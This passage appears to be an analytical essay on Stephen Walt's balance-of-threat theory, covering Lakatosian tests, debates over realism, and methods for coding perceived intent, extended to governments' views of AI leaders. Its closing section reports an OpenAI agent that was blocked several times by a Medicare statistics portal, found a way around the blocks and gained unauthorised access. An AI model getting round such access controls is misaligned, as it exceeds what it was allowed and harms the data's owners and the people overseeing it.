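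His strongest evidence against Christensen and Snyder comes from the political scientist James Morrow. Governments in the 1860s also believed that attack had the advantage, yet the states that Prussia threatened in 1866 and 1870 did not bind themselves together in alliances. This is a real difficulty for the refinement, but it also shows that the refinement rules out some outcomes. It is also hard to establish what governments believed. Christensen and Snyder treat the 1930s as a time of confidence in defence, but in 1938 the French general staff feared that Germany would destroy the French air force within days.

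Vasquez's criticism is strongest against an earlier article by the Elmans, a 1995 reply to Schroeder. They argued that a state can respond to a threat by balancing, bandwagoning, expanding, starting a preventive war, hiding or trying to rise above the quarrel, and that all of these are compatible with realist assumptions. Only a state that valued others' interests as much as its own would contradict those assumptions. A paradigm that broad may help scholars organise their thoughts, but it doesn't help a forecaster, because every government she studies will do one of those things.

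### Whether Walt predicted anything new

If the fourth indicator is about realism, Walt's own theory has to be judged by the second and third, which concern whether he identified a new fact and whether anyone checked it on cases other than those that had prompted the revision.

Walt said that he had. According to Vasquez, he cited two findings, drawn partly from later articles. No broad coalition had formed against the United States during the Cold War, and the governments of Eastern Europe had not combined to resist Germany or the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Vasquez refused to count either finding because each is another failure to balance against power and so belongs "by definition" to the evidence that Walt's concept was meant to explain away.

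Vasquez's rule is too strict. We can test two theories against each other only where their predictions differ, and wherever Walt is right and Waltz is wrong, states will have failed to balance against power. Under Vasquez's rule, no such case could help Walt, however new it was. Lakatos was less strict, since he counted a fact as novel if the old theory made it improbable or even ruled it out. It makes more sense to exclude only the particular alliances Walt used to build his theory. Alliances he had not yet examined can test it, even if they show the same pattern.

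Walt's examples are weak for other reasons. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union and also had richer allies, but this was one of the puzzles that led Walt to revise Waltz's theory, so explaining it is weak support for the revision. In the 1930s, the East European governments were clearly threatened but failed to balance, which fits Walt's theory only through its exceptions for states that are weak or have no allies.

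The theory's claims about when weak states will bandwagon and how offensive capabilities affect alliances are better candidates, because they go beyond the observation that states do not balance against power. In 1988 Walt tested his ideas on the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, a largely new set of countries, and again found that balancing was the usual response. But he still did the coding himself, the period was still the Cold War, and he could look up how each case had ended.

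Walt's *Revolution and War* (1996) comes closer to what Vasquez demanded, a prediction about something other than alliances. Walt argued that revolutions raise the risk of war because the new regime and its neighbours misjudge each other's intentions and strength. Scholars already knew that wars often follow revolutions, but Elie Zahar, a philosopher who developed Lakatos's ideas, proposed that a known fact can count as novel if the theorist did not use it to construct the theory. By that looser standard, the book is a modest success for Walt.

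#### The years after the Cold War

The best test would use events after 1987 and be carried out by someone other than Walt. Michael Mastanduno, an American political scientist, came fairly close in a 1997 article. After the Soviet Union dissolved, balance-of-power theory predicted that a coalition would form against the United States, whereas Walt's theory predicted little balancing as long as the other major states saw it as benign. Mastanduno found that those states' security policies fitted Walt's theory better.

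He then turned to trade and money. He predicted from Walt's theory that Washington would use its economic power to support its security strategy, for example by reassuring possible challengers. He found instead that it mostly pursued its own economic advantage, which he credited to balance-of-power theory. Vasquez objects that "balancing" had been stretched to cover any pursuit of economic self-interest, and that a Marxist or a mercantilist could claim the same evidence. Vasquez is right about the label. But in this study Walt's theory, taken alone, produced one prediction that held and one that failed, so it ran a greater risk of being refuted than Vasquez allows.

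The success is less impressive because Mastanduno was writing six years after the Soviet collapse and already knew that no coalition had formed against the United States. Other states may also have judged that the United States was too strong to oppose, whatever they thought of its intentions.

Walt did put some forecasts in writing before the events. Muravchik, a neoconservative opponent of Walt's, quotes him in the polemic *Muravchik Responds* as writing in 1987 that the balance of world power was "likely to remain extremely stable". That forecast proved wrong when the Berlin Wall came down two years later, but the Soviet Union's troubles were largely internal, and a theory of alliances explains little about such troubles. In the 1990 edition, Walt wrote that perceptions of rivalry between the United States and Japan were growing, now that the Soviet threat no longer gave them a strong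 motive to cooperate.

This second remark follows much more directly from the theory, yet Japan and the United States are still allies. Walt could answer that China and North Korea replaced the Soviet Union as the threat that held the alliance together. That may well be true, but it is an explanation after the fact. For it to be a prediction, someone would have had to say in 1990 which new threat would be enough to sustain the alliance.

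Replacing power with threat made the prediction easier to refute in one case. Waltz expected China, Japan or both to balance against the United States, but in 2000 he wrote that his theory could predict that a new balance would form, not how long that would take. Without a deadline, the prediction can never fail. Walt's theory implies that Japan should not turn against the United States as long as Tokyo fears China more, so a Japanese government that did so would immediately count against the theory.

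#### Schroeder's European evidence

The evidence most damaging to Walt comes from Schroeder. Vasquez uses it against Waltz, but it also applies to Walt because it concerns how states responded to crucial threats to their security. By Schroeder's account, states more often hid from Napoleon or joined him than resisted him, and many of those that did fight had no choice because France kept attacking them.

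Waltz, Christensen and Snyder dispute this reading. Christensen and Snyder ask how Germany came to lose the Second World War if nobody balanced against it. Vasquez replies that we can't learn whether states prefer to balance from a country that fights only once it has been invaded. He is right that almost any history would fit the theory if such fighting counted as balancing, but Britain declared war on Germany in 1939 without having been attacked, so the record is more mixed than he suggests.

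If Schroeder's reading is correct, balance-of-threat theory fails for the great powers of modern Europe, so it cannot also fit every outcome. Walt's revision produced some new predictions, but the evidence for them outside the original cases is thin and mostly retrospective. By Lakatos's test, the revision was a modest theoretical advance, but it only partly meets the test's empirical requirement.

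### Other standards, and what they ask of a forecast

Walt took part in two later disputes about how to judge theories. In 1999 he attacked the growing use of formal models, meaning theories written as mathematics, in security studies. He judged theories by whether they were precise and consistent, whether they were original, and whether the evidence supported them. He thought many formal models were consistent but contained little that was new. His demand for originality is close to the demand for novelty that he had told Vasquez not to insist on two years earlier.

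Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow replied that consistency has to come first. If a theory's assumptions contradict each other, a reader can derive any conclusion from them, and no evidence can count for or against the theory. Robert Powell, another modeller, defended writing assumptions out so that others can check each step of the reasoning.

Their standard helps guard against explanation after the fact. An analyst who explains in words why an alliance formed can add an assumption without noticing. If she has to write down the scores, the weights and the rule for combining them, the added assumption becomes visible. Walt's verbal theory is incomplete in this respect but not contradictory, and anyone can fill in the missing weights before making a forecast. Consistency can't show that a theory is right, however. A consistent formula could treat the nearer of two strong states as always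 the greater threat, but it would be wrong about Canada, which allied with the neighboring United States against the more distant Soviet Union.

The other dispute went the opposite way, with John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, and Walt complaining in *Leaving Theory Behind* (2013) that scholars of international relations were testing too many hypotheses with too little theory behind them. They accepted testing but objected to statistical work that finds correlations without a good account of why they occur, because such work often measures the wrong things and its results don't accumulate into broader knowledge. They also wanted researchers to examine individual cases to check whether the causes a theory names were really operating.

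This is good advice for a forecaster, particularly when there are few past cases to extrapolate from. A correlation between distance and alliances in the age of battleships may not hold after technology changes, and only someone who knows why distance mattered can guess whether it still will. The advice also means that she should forecast reasons as well as outcomes. Suppose she predicts that a government will side with L because it fears C. If it does side with L, but its officials discuss only access to L's market in their internal papers, she was right for the wrong reason and should not expect the same reasoning to work when the trade figures change.

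Putting theory first can lead scholars to keep a persuasive theory despite a poor record. Waltz's preference for explanation makes this risk greater, since a theorist who treats prediction as secondary has no obvious point at which to stop defending the theory. Lakatos's test is the most demanding of these standards for a forecaster, because she earns no credit for explaining alliances she already knew about. To meet it, she has to name one version of the theory, write down a prediction that a rival version would not make, and change neither until the governments have acted.

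## Judging whether the theory is still realist

Even when a forecast comes true, it may be unclear which theory it supports. Suppose a government sides with a strong, distant democracy against a weaker dictatorship next door. A follower of Walt will say the neighbour was the greater threat and count the case as evidence for realism. A liberal scholar can reply that the neighbour was threatening because it was a dictatorship. Legro and Moravcsik think the liberal often has the better claim, because Walt relies heavily on perceived intent, which they do not regard as a realist cause.

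### Three assumptions

Legro and Moravcsik judge a paradigm by whether its assumptions are consistent with one another and whether they differ from those of its rivals. They propose three core assumptions for realism:

- Rational, unitary actors in anarchy. States act as single units and choose efficient means to their ends. Tribes or city-states would also qualify if they controlled the use of force in their territory.
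- Fixed and conflicting preferences. States compete for scarce goods such as land, trade or security, and what they want does not vary with their domestic politics.
- The primacy of material capabilities. States settle their conflicts by threatening or bribing one another. The side with more resources can afford more of both, so it tends to get its way.

The assumption about preferences is less restrictive than it looks. It concerns only what states want, so a state that wants its neighbour's province may still sign a treaty because war would do it too much harm. Legro and Moravcsik also let realists assume that governments act "as if" everyone's aims conflict when they can't tell which states are dangerous. A realist theory can therefore include a state that wants only to be safe, provided that state has to assume the worst about others.

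Legro and Moravcsik compare realism with three other schools. Liberal theories explain what states want through their societies and domestic politics. Epistemic theories, the pair's own label, stress shared beliefs about how the world works and which policies succeed. Institutionalist theories stress treaties and organisations that supply information and make promises more believable. All three schools can accept that rational states act under anarchy, so only the assumptions about preferences and material power make realism distinctive.

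Perceived intent can violate either of these. If the Soviet Union really wanted to expand and the United States did not, states' preferences varied, and the explanation of West European alliances is partly liberal. If the two superpowers wanted much the same thing but West Europeans believed otherwise, the explanation is epistemic. Legro and Moravcsik complain that Walt does not make clear which he means, and they say the cause is not material in either case.

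This affects what a forecaster should watch. If domestic politics makes a state aggressive, a coup or an election should change how its neighbours respond. But if the neighbours' beliefs determine their response, their fear may outlast the regime that caused it.

The verdict also depends on accepting this definition of realism. Vasquez uses a looser one, derived mainly from Morgenthau, in which states are the most important actors, domestic politics differs sharply from international politics, and international relations is a struggle for power and peace. Walt easily qualifies as a realist under this definition, and Vasquez needs him to, because his criticism is that realists contradict one another. If Legro and Moravcsik are right that Walt's theory isn't realist, some of the contradictions Vasquez found are ordinary disagreements between realism and other schools.

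### Why finding balancing is weak evidence for realism

Walt's main finding, that states usually balance, does not settle whether his theory is still realist, because, as Legro and Moravcsik point out, nearly every school expects states to balance. If all four schools gave balancing an 80 per cent chance in some crisis and the government did balance, the result would not favour any school over the others. Legro and Moravcsik also disagree with Vasquez, because they do not think balancing by itself is a strong test of realism.

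Waltz raised a different objection in *Evaluating Theories* (1997), replying to Vasquez that traditional and structural realists start from different assumptions and do not belong in a single paradigm. Structural realists, including Waltz, explain outcomes by anarchy and the distribution of power. He also thought that Walt had brought in causes from outside the theory. Legro and Moravcsik quote him as writing that Walt had "unfortunately taken the imaginative application of the theory to be a new one".

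Waltz insisted on separating theory from analysis, a distinction that *Another Waltz?*, an article on his methods, examines. A theory of international politics includes a few general causes, while an analysis of a particular decision also needs facts about the case. An engineer who allows for air resistance when calculating how a feather will fall has not discovered a new law of gravity. Similarly, Waltz could say that Walt had applied balance-of-power theory to the Middle East and added facts about what Arab governments thought of Nasser.

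This understates Walt's claim, which was that perceived intent affects alliances generally, not only in one case. The defence also creates a problem for Waltz. In Cold War Europe, the added causes reversed the prediction based on power alone. If that can happen in such an important case, anyone who wants to predict alliances also needs a theory of those causes.

### The replies of 2000

In *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?*, published the following year, five scholars, including Feaver and Hellmann, replied to Legro and Moravcsik in separate letters. Legro and Moravcsik answered the letters together. Walt was not among the five, although Legro and Moravcsik had thanked him for correcting their account of his work.

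Peter Feaver argued that realism is as much about what happens to states as about what they do. Pride, ideology or domestic politics may lead a government to ignore the distribution of power, but realists expect it to suffer as a result. In Thucydides' history, the islanders of Melos defied Athens out of pride, and the Athenians destroyed their city. By this standard, Nehru's trust in China is not a problem for realism, because India lost its 1962 war with China.

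Feaver admitted that realists have no agreed measure of punishment and can easily argue in a circle by calling a policy unwise because it failed. He also acknowledged that democracies seem to do unusually well in wars and crises. If they ignore the pressures of the international system and still prosper, he wrote, realism's main causal claim is wrong for that period. Feaver's defence does not help Walt much, since Walt's central claim is about which states governments oppose, not whether they later regret their choices. Legro and Moravcsik liked Feaver's proposal as a research project but said that it needs a baseline. Nobody can tell whether a state has suffered for ignoring power without first knowing what a state guided by power would have done.

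Gunther Hellmann thought the whole dispute was about labels. He compared Legro and Moravcsik's article to a hostile takeover, in which liberals set the borders of realism and claimed what lay outside. In his view, a school of thought is held together only by what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblances, meaning that its members have overlapping similarities but need not all share any one feature. Legro and Moravcsik respected this position more than the others because it was consistent, but they pointed out that Hellmann went on using the schools as categories. Vague categories may be good enough for a historian of ideas, but a researcher who wants to know whether realism or liberalism explains an alliance better has to decide which causes belong to each.

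Schweller replied that realists had always distinguished satisfied states from ambitious ones. The United States used its power both to contain the Soviet Union and to rebuild Western Europe, so an analyst needs to know what a state wants as well as how strong it is. A blog post, *A tale of two realisms* (2022), defends Walt on similar grounds, arguing that he strengthened the theory and brought it closer to its classical roots by including intentions.

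This is persuasive as history, but Legro and Moravcsik read Morgenthau as describing different strategies in a common struggle for power, not different underlying desires. They also doubted that Schweller could trace states' ambitions to power. He had suggested that winners of the last great war usually want to preserve the order they created, yet Italy and Japan were on the winning side in 1918 and both later tried to overturn it.

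Jeffrey Taliaferro argued that power affects policy through officials' perceptions. A government has to notice that a rival is growing stronger before it can respond, so a realist may study what officials believed. He would call a theory realist as long as power, rather than domestic politics or ideology, remains the main cause. That standard is sensible, but Walt's theory probably doesn't meet it. Legro and Moravcsik answered that Walt's account of the Cold War gives most of the weight to causes other than power. They also asked why anyone should call a mixed explanation realist rather than liberal.

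William Wohlforth made the most damaging reply by showing that Waltz rejected all three proposed assumptions in his 1979 book. Waltz wrote that states' aims may be "endlessly varied" and that his theory does not require states to be rational. His list of capabilities includes political stability and competence, which are not material resources. If Waltz's theory fails the test, it is not a serious objection that Walt's does too. Wohlforth also asked how the definition treats technology, which is material but not obviously a resource. The same question arises about distance, one of Walt's four elements of threat, although Legro and Moravcsik treat it as a realist cause.

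In his work on the Cold War, Wohlforth had found that officials judged the balance of power better than the crude measures political scientists use. He therefore treated their perceptions as evidence of real power rather than as a competing explanation. Legro and Moravcsik asked how he could know this if nobody can measure power accurately. Without an independent measure, a scholar may infer how much power states had from how events turned out, which is the same circularity that threatens tests of perceived intent.

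Legro and Moravcsik replied that they were classifying arguments, not people. They accepted explanations that combine power with ideology, and used such explanations themselves, but objected to calling them successes for realism. They also complained that none of their critics had offered better core assumptions or shown how recent realist explanations differ from liberal ones. This was a little unfair to Feaver and Taliaferro, who had each suggested a way to recognise a realist theory. They also didn't really deal with Wohlforth's evidence about Waltz. Their article had called Waltz's theory "broadly consistent" with their assumptions, despite what they described as his curious reluctance to state two of them.

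### If structure is only one influence

Waltz wrote that the structure of the international system "shapes and shoves" states. The American political scientists Stacie Goddard and Daniel Nexon read him as saying that structure is one influence on policy among several, and that governments can resist it. A scholar who explains such resistance by domestic politics or beliefs therefore adds to Waltz's theory without contradicting it. Nexon considers balance-of-threat theory consistent with this kind of realism.

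This is a fair reading of Waltz, but it makes realism weaker. Nexon places balance-of-power theories on a scale from strong versions, in which balancing always prevents one state from dominating the others, to weak ones, in which it is merely a significant influence. He notes that Waltz's theory, if weakened far enough, becomes hard to distinguish from most other contemporary realism. He also warns that the more realists explain threats by lobbying or by socially constructed ideas, the less anarchy explains.

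The claim that structure has some influence is compatible with almost any single decision. To make it useful, a realist would have to say roughly how large the influence is, such as how much more likely a state is to seek allies when its rival's military spending doubles and nothing else changes.

### Deriving intent from power and signals

Even by Legro and Moravcsik's strict definition, Walt could keep perceived intent in his theory and remain a realist if material conditions explained those perceptions. They accept that a realist may trace perceptions back to the distribution of power, and cite Waltz as having done this. In the 2000 exchange they offered to exempt Wohlforth and Schweller from their criticism if power "overwhelmingly" drove the changes in perceptions and interests that the two had documented, and Walt should get the same exemption on the same condition.

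The American scholars Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd come closest to such an explanation. Glaser argues that states that want only security can cooperate if they can convince one another that they are not "greedy", his term for states that want more than security. A costly signal can help, meaning an action that a greedy state would lose too much by copying. Talk is not enough, because a greedy state would also claim to be peaceful.

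Suppose a state can withdraw its tanks from a border. It would gain its neighbour's trust, worth 5 units to it, but lose protection worth 3. A greedy state would also lose the chance of a conquest worth 8, for a total loss of 11. Only a security-seeking state gains by withdrawing, so the neighbour can conclude that a state that withdraws is not greedy. But if the tanks could return overnight, a security-seeking state might lose only 0.5 by withdrawing, and a greedy state only 1. Both would withdraw, so the neighbour could not tell which kind it faced.

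Distance and military technology therefore affect how much a signal reveals, which is encouraging for a realist. Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A surprise attack would have needed forces of this kind, so the cuts revealed much more than another speech about peace would have.

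Signals explain how beliefs change better than they explain where beliefs start. Suppose a security-seeking state would make some gesture 60 per cent of the time and a greedy one 10 per cent of the time. A neighbour that sees the gesture should divide its odds that the state is greedy by six. If it began by putting the chance of greed at 50 per cent, it would now put it at about 14 per cent. A neighbour that began at 90 per cent would still put it at 60 per cent. If the two neighbours are equally strong and exposed, material conditions don't explain why one remains afraid.

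The Western leaders judging Gorbachev also started from different beliefs. Margaret Thatcher said in November 1988 that the Cold War was over, but Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said in January 1989 that it was not. Both governments were assessing the same Soviet army, though the United States had wider responsibilities and perhaps more reason for caution.

To save the label in this way, a researcher would have to show that states in similar positions form similar beliefs about a rival, and that knowing the rival's regime or ideology does not improve her predictions once she has accounted for its forces, its location and its costly signals. Both would be hard to show. The United States worries far more about North Korea's nuclear weapons than about Britain's larger arsenal. A defender of the signalling account can answer that Britain has tied its forces to America's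 for decades and given up some independence to do so. That is a good answer, but it doesn't explain why Britain wanted to send such signals and North Korea did not. Iran after its revolution is at least as difficult for the account, since Saudi Arabia came to fear Iran more while Iran's armed forces grew weaker.

Legro and Moravcsik doubt that Glaser and Kydd are still realists. Glaser adds the costs of obtaining information and making agreements, which institutionalists already study, and he tells governments to consider motives as well as capabilities. Kydd brings in ideology and whether a state is a democracy. Under their own definition, realists may treat all states as potential enemies because governments can't tell which ones are dangerous. But once costly signals let a government identify the peaceful ones, it no longer has to assume the worst, and the theorist has to explain why some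 states are greedy.

Signals can therefore make perceived intent easier to study, but they don't make it a realist cause. At most, they show that material conditions explain part of that perception.

### Where the label affects the test

Whether a theory is realist is a separate question from whether it can be tested. The claim that democracies do not fight one another is liberal but testable, since a single clear war between two established democracies would count heavily against it. Waltz's expectation that a new balance of power would form at some unspecified time is realist but not testable. The core assumptions of a paradigm are often untestable too. Vasquez gives the example of the assumption that states are the most important actors. It explains nothing by itself, so scholars can judge it only through the theories they build on it.

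Arguing about definitions is unlikely to settle the matter. Lake (2013), whose work on trade Legro and Moravcsik had counted as properly realist, concluded that the field's great debates had clarified scholars' assumptions but that "nothing was ever resolved". A forecaster doesn't need the question settled, because Walt's predictions about which state a government will oppose are the same whether or not his theory is called realist.

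The label does matter when she chooses which rival explanations to test. If she calls perceived intent realist and counts ideology, regime type and past conduct as part of it, the only rival left is a theory of pure power, and outperforming that theory won't show which part of perceived intent mattered. Legro and Moravcsik want tests that separate these causes. The table gives each school's expectation and an observation that would favour it.

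| School | When states should balance | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | When another state has greater material power | Neighbours respond to a build-up in the same way whatever the regime behind it |
| Liberal | When another state's domestic politics make it aggressive | A change of regime alters the response while military forces stay the same |
| Epistemic | When governments believe that balancing works | Similar states respond differently because they learned different lessons from past wars |
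| Institutionalist | Through shared institutions | A new inspection agreement alters the response before forces or regimes change |

The explanations can be hard to separate, as the case of Argentina and Brazil shows. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and in 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. A liberal can credit democracy for the end of their rivalry, and an institutionalist can credit the inspections. But the two countries' military governments had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. A realist can point out that Brazil's economy had outgrown Argentina's, but under balance-of-power theory, Argentina should then have sought allies against Brazil.

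The order in which an analyst considers the explanations also affects the result. Many scholars start with power and turn to other causes only for what power leaves unexplained. Legro and Moravcsik object that this credits power whenever several explanations fit equally well. Russia, for example, is strong, authoritarian and close to Estonia, which it once ruled, so an analyst who began with power might never consider the other explanations.

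They recommend explaining what governments want and believe before working out how those governments will use their resources. Walt's theory fits this procedure well. Liberal and epistemic theories can help explain why a government thinks another state is hostile, and the material elements of threat can help predict how it will respond. Balance-of-threat theory therefore combines realism with other schools, which is not a drawback for someone who wants accurate forecasts.

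The forecaster has to keep the parts separate when she checks the results. Suppose a democracy keeps using another democracy's AI models and does not try to build its own. It may trust a fellow democracy, believe that nobody could turn the technology against it, rely on a treaty that guarantees access, or lack the computing power to do anything else. Its choice alone would not show which explanation was right, so she should decide beforehand what further evidence would distinguish them.

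## Measuring perceived intent before the response is known

Evidence for Walt's theory becomes circular when analysts infer a government's beliefs from its response, with no record of what it believed before it acted.

In an invented example, a country called Arvia signs a defence pact with a distant great power. An analyst concludes that Arvia must have felt threatened by its neighbour Belmark, and then cites that threat to explain the pact. If Arvia had signed nothing, she could have said that it considered Belmark harmless. Both outcomes fit the theory because her only evidence of how Arvia saw Belmark is what Arvia did.

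Now suppose she finds a memo that Arvia's foreign minister wrote the previous autumn, before anyone had proposed a pact. The pact supports the theory if he expected Belmark to seize a border district, but it needs another explanation if he thought Belmark only wanted lower tariffs. This test isn't circular because he wrote the memo before the response, and not to justify one.

Walt himself has come close to making the circular argument. Wikiwand's *Balance of threat*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, quotes him as saying that the puzzle of why states have not balanced against American power "vanishes" once we focus on threats, because most other powers have not seen the United States as a major threat. He may well be right about how they saw it, but the mildness of their balancing cannot also be the evidence that they saw no major threat.

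Evidence that predates a response is not necessarily independent of it. In 1934 a committee of British officials named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy", a year before the government publicly committed itself to rearming. But the committee's job was to recommend how to repair gaps in Britain's forces, which gave its members a reason to name a serious enemy. A second source with no stake in military spending would be a useful check.

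Knowing the outcome can mislead even a careful analyst. Suppose ten governments felt threatened and ten did not, and five in each group balanced, so feeling threatened made no difference. An analyst who knows the outcomes must classify four doubtful cases. He moves two governments that balanced into the threatened group and two that did not balance out of it. Seven of the ten governments he classifies as threatened then count as having balanced, compared with three of the other ten, so the theory appears to work.

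### Possible sources and their biases

Intelligence assessments come closest to what is needed to test the theory, because governments commission them to find out what a rival will do and usually keep them secret. But analysts may fear missing an attack more than raising a false alarm. They find it easier to count weapons than to discover motives, so they may infer hostile intentions from large forces, in which case the test would count offensive capabilities twice. Leaders may ignore the assessments anyway. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain told his sister in a private letter that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

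Internal papers such as this letter can be very revealing, but officials also write them to win arguments with their colleagues. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the purpose of NSC-68, a secret 1950 paper urging a large military build-up, was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". Most such papers also stay closed for decades. Britain normally releases government records after 20 years, so a forecaster could not read this year's cabinet papers until about 2046.

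Speeches are available immediately, but leaders often give them to justify a policy they have already chosen. A leader who depends on a powerful ally may also keep quiet about his doubts. Speeches are better evidence of perceived intent if they predate any proposal to respond, or if the speaker had something to lose by making them.

Defence reviews appear periodically and often name other states, so an analyst can compare how successive editions describe them. In its 2010 strategic concept, NATO sought "a true strategic partnership" with Russia, while in the 2022 edition it called Russia the "most significant and direct threat" to its members. The twelve-year gap is a problem because Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, between the two editions. Officials also negotiate the wording of these reviews, and ministries use them to defend their budgets.

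An interviewer can ask officials directly about intent, which makes interviews valuable before the response. Afterwards, people tend to remember having expected what happened.

Opinion polls have clear dates, but they measure the views of the public, not the government, and the wording affects what they measure. An Australian poll from August 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, found that 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity. Someone who fears losing his job to a chatbot could call AI a risk without suspecting any foreign government.

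A forecaster will mostly have to combine defence reviews, early speeches and interviews, with polls as weaker evidence. If archives later contradict her scores for perceived intent, she should correct the scores but leave the original forecast unchanged.

### A coding procedure

Coding here means scoring documents by fixed rules, so that someone else could repeat the work. The analyst should publish the rules before anyone reads the documents.

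1. Choose whose perception to measure. It should belong to the people who will decide on the response. In November 1950 India's deputy prime minister, Vallabhbhai Patel, wrote to Nehru that China did not regard India as a friend. An analyst who relied on Patel's letter would have scored India as suspicious of China, but Nehru made the policy.
2. List the types of document, then read all of them or a random sample. A researcher who goes looking for alarming passages will find some in almost any government's files.
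3. Set a cut-off date before the first sign that officials were considering the response. The date of the announcement is too late, because governments can negotiate a pact for months before they reveal it.
4. Score each document on a scale that has a described case for every point.
5. Use at least two coders who work separately and do not know how the government responded.
6. Report how often the coders agreed before they discussed their differences.

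The scale below measures only beliefs about intent, such as "they would cut off our access if we voted against them." It excludes beliefs about capability, such as "they could cut off our access."

| Score | What officials believe about the other state | Described case, for an AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It means to help them | Ministers expect the leader to keep supplying its models in a crisis, even at some cost to itself |
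| 1 | It pursues its own interests but does not want to harm them | Officials complain that the leader's firms charge too much and pay too little tax |
| 2 | It may want to harm them, but they cannot tell | Officials plan for a loss of access because they do not know what the leader wants |
| 3 | It means to coerce them | Ministers expect the leader to withhold models until they repeal a law |
| 4 | It means to attack them or overthrow their government | Officials expect the leader to use its models to disable the power grid |

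Coders also need a separate mark for "no evidence". If no available record shows a government discussing another state's intentions, the government may trust that state completely or may have kept its discussions secret, so silence should not count as a zero. Coders should not substitute the other state's conduct for what governments believed about its intentions. A 2024 study, for example, codes China's intent from its covert operations, but other governments can respond only to operations they have discovered or suspect.

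Keeping coders ignorant of the outcome is hard with famous cases, since most historians would recognize Chamberlain's letter even with the names removed. A language model used as a coder has the same weakness, because its training data probably include the outcome. Forecasts avoid this problem because the response has not happened yet.

The rate of agreement can be misleading if most documents are harmless. Suppose two coders each read 50 documents and each mark ten as hostile, but only six of those are the same. They agree on 42 of the 50 documents, or 84 per cent, which looks good. But if each had marked ten at random, they would have agreed on about 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

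(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 0.5 is mediocre, and it is that low because the coders disagreed about eight of the 14 documents that at least one of them had marked as hostile. For a scale with several points, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 0 and 4.

### What survey experiments can show

In historical records, power and perceived intent often change together. Researchers can separate them in a survey by giving randomly chosen groups slightly different descriptions of the same situation. Realists expect people to fear a more powerful group, while scholars who stress shared ideas expect a common identity to reduce that fear. *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) compared these explanations in experiments and found that both power and identity mattered. *The impact of value similarity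 and power on the perception of threat* (García-Retamero, Müller and Rousseau, 2012) later examined shared values in the same way.

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a hypothetical country that was close to building nuclear weapons. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked whether they would support a military strike. Describing it as a democracy reduced support by about 13 percentage points in Britain and 11 in the United States, mainly because the country seemed less threatening and an attack seemed less moral. Changes in the expected costs of a strike mattered much less. The country was about to acquire the same weapon in both versions, so this is good evidence that perceived threat can change while power stays the same.

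A single word can carry more information than the researcher intended, however. In 2025 Brian Rathbun, Christopher Parker and Caleb Pomeroy argued that American respondents assume democracies are mostly white, and that this assumption, not democracy, explains their reluctance to attack. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data by splitting the effect of the word "democracy" into two paths:

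total effect = α × β + γ

α is how much the word raises the belief that the country is mostly white, β is how much that belief changes support for war, and γ is the effect of everything else. If the word raised the belief by 20 percentage points, and holding the belief lowered support by 10 points, race would account for only a 2-point fall in support. If either α or β is zero, race explains none of the effect.

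Tomz and Weeks found no good evidence for either link. Respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one. Two researchers also coded what respondents wrote about the imaginary country, without knowing which version each person had read. They found no mention of skin colour in hundreds of answers. Even when they counted words such as "Iranian" or "Western", fewer than one respondent in 20, on average, had used such a term. In an earlier survey that asked directly about race, though, people were more likely to guess that a democracy was mostly white.

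A direct question about whether an AI leader has hostile intent can produce a belief that an official would not otherwise have thought about. Interviewers should therefore ask officials to describe the leader in their own words before asking about hostile intent.

An experiment that compared an "American" AI model with a "Chinese" one would be hard to interpret, because the labels also suggest a political system, an alliance and a history. A better experiment would vary three facts about an unnamed country: how far ahead its models are, whether its government controls the laboratory, and whether it has ever cut off a customer for political reasons. If about half the respondents support a policy, researchers would need about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in support.

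Results from one country may not hold in another. In Brazil and China, United Nations approval affects support for using force more than the target's political system does, and Chinese respondents hardly distinguish between democracies and other states once approval is taken into account. Among 879 Chinese respondents in one sample, those led to feel that their side was powerful saw more threat abroad, particularly if they already thought other countries had aggressive intentions towards China. None of Walt's four elements of threat measures how powerful a government itself feels, so his theory does not predict this result.

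These experiments show how respondents judge a short description of an imaginary country, not what a cabinet believes about a real one it may have dealt with for decades. Joshua Kertzer, an American political scientist, compared experiments on leaders with similar ones on the public and found that the two groups usually respond in much the same way. That makes the results more relevant to governments, but an official who answers a survey is not risking an alliance. The experiments can therefore justify including perceived intent in a forecast, but they cannot be used to score a particular government.

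### Coding beliefs about an AI leader

The four elements of threat were designed for states with armies, but private companies own many of the most capable AI models. If a company stops serving a foreign ministry, it may be obeying its government, protecting itself from a lawsuit or dropping an unprofitable customer, and the ministry may not know which.

Intentions are also harder to infer from AI than from many older weapons. Tanks massed on a border suggest an invasion, and withdrawing them can be a credible signal of restraint. But the same AI model can help a hospital repair its software and help an intelligence service break into someone else's. Foreign officials who see a new data centre therefore learn little about how its owner will use it.

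Coders should score the company and its home state separately. They should transfer a score from the company to the state only if the officials whose views they are measuring connect the two themselves. Those officials might believe that the state ordered the company's conduct, knowingly allowed it, or would protect the company from the consequences. Even a mistaken belief can drive a government to balance, so coders should record what the officials believed and not let their own suspicions of the state affect its score.

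### The Medicare breach as a hard case

In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister of Australia, said in *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to investigate public spending on medicine. The portal blocked the model several times, but the model found a way around the blocks.

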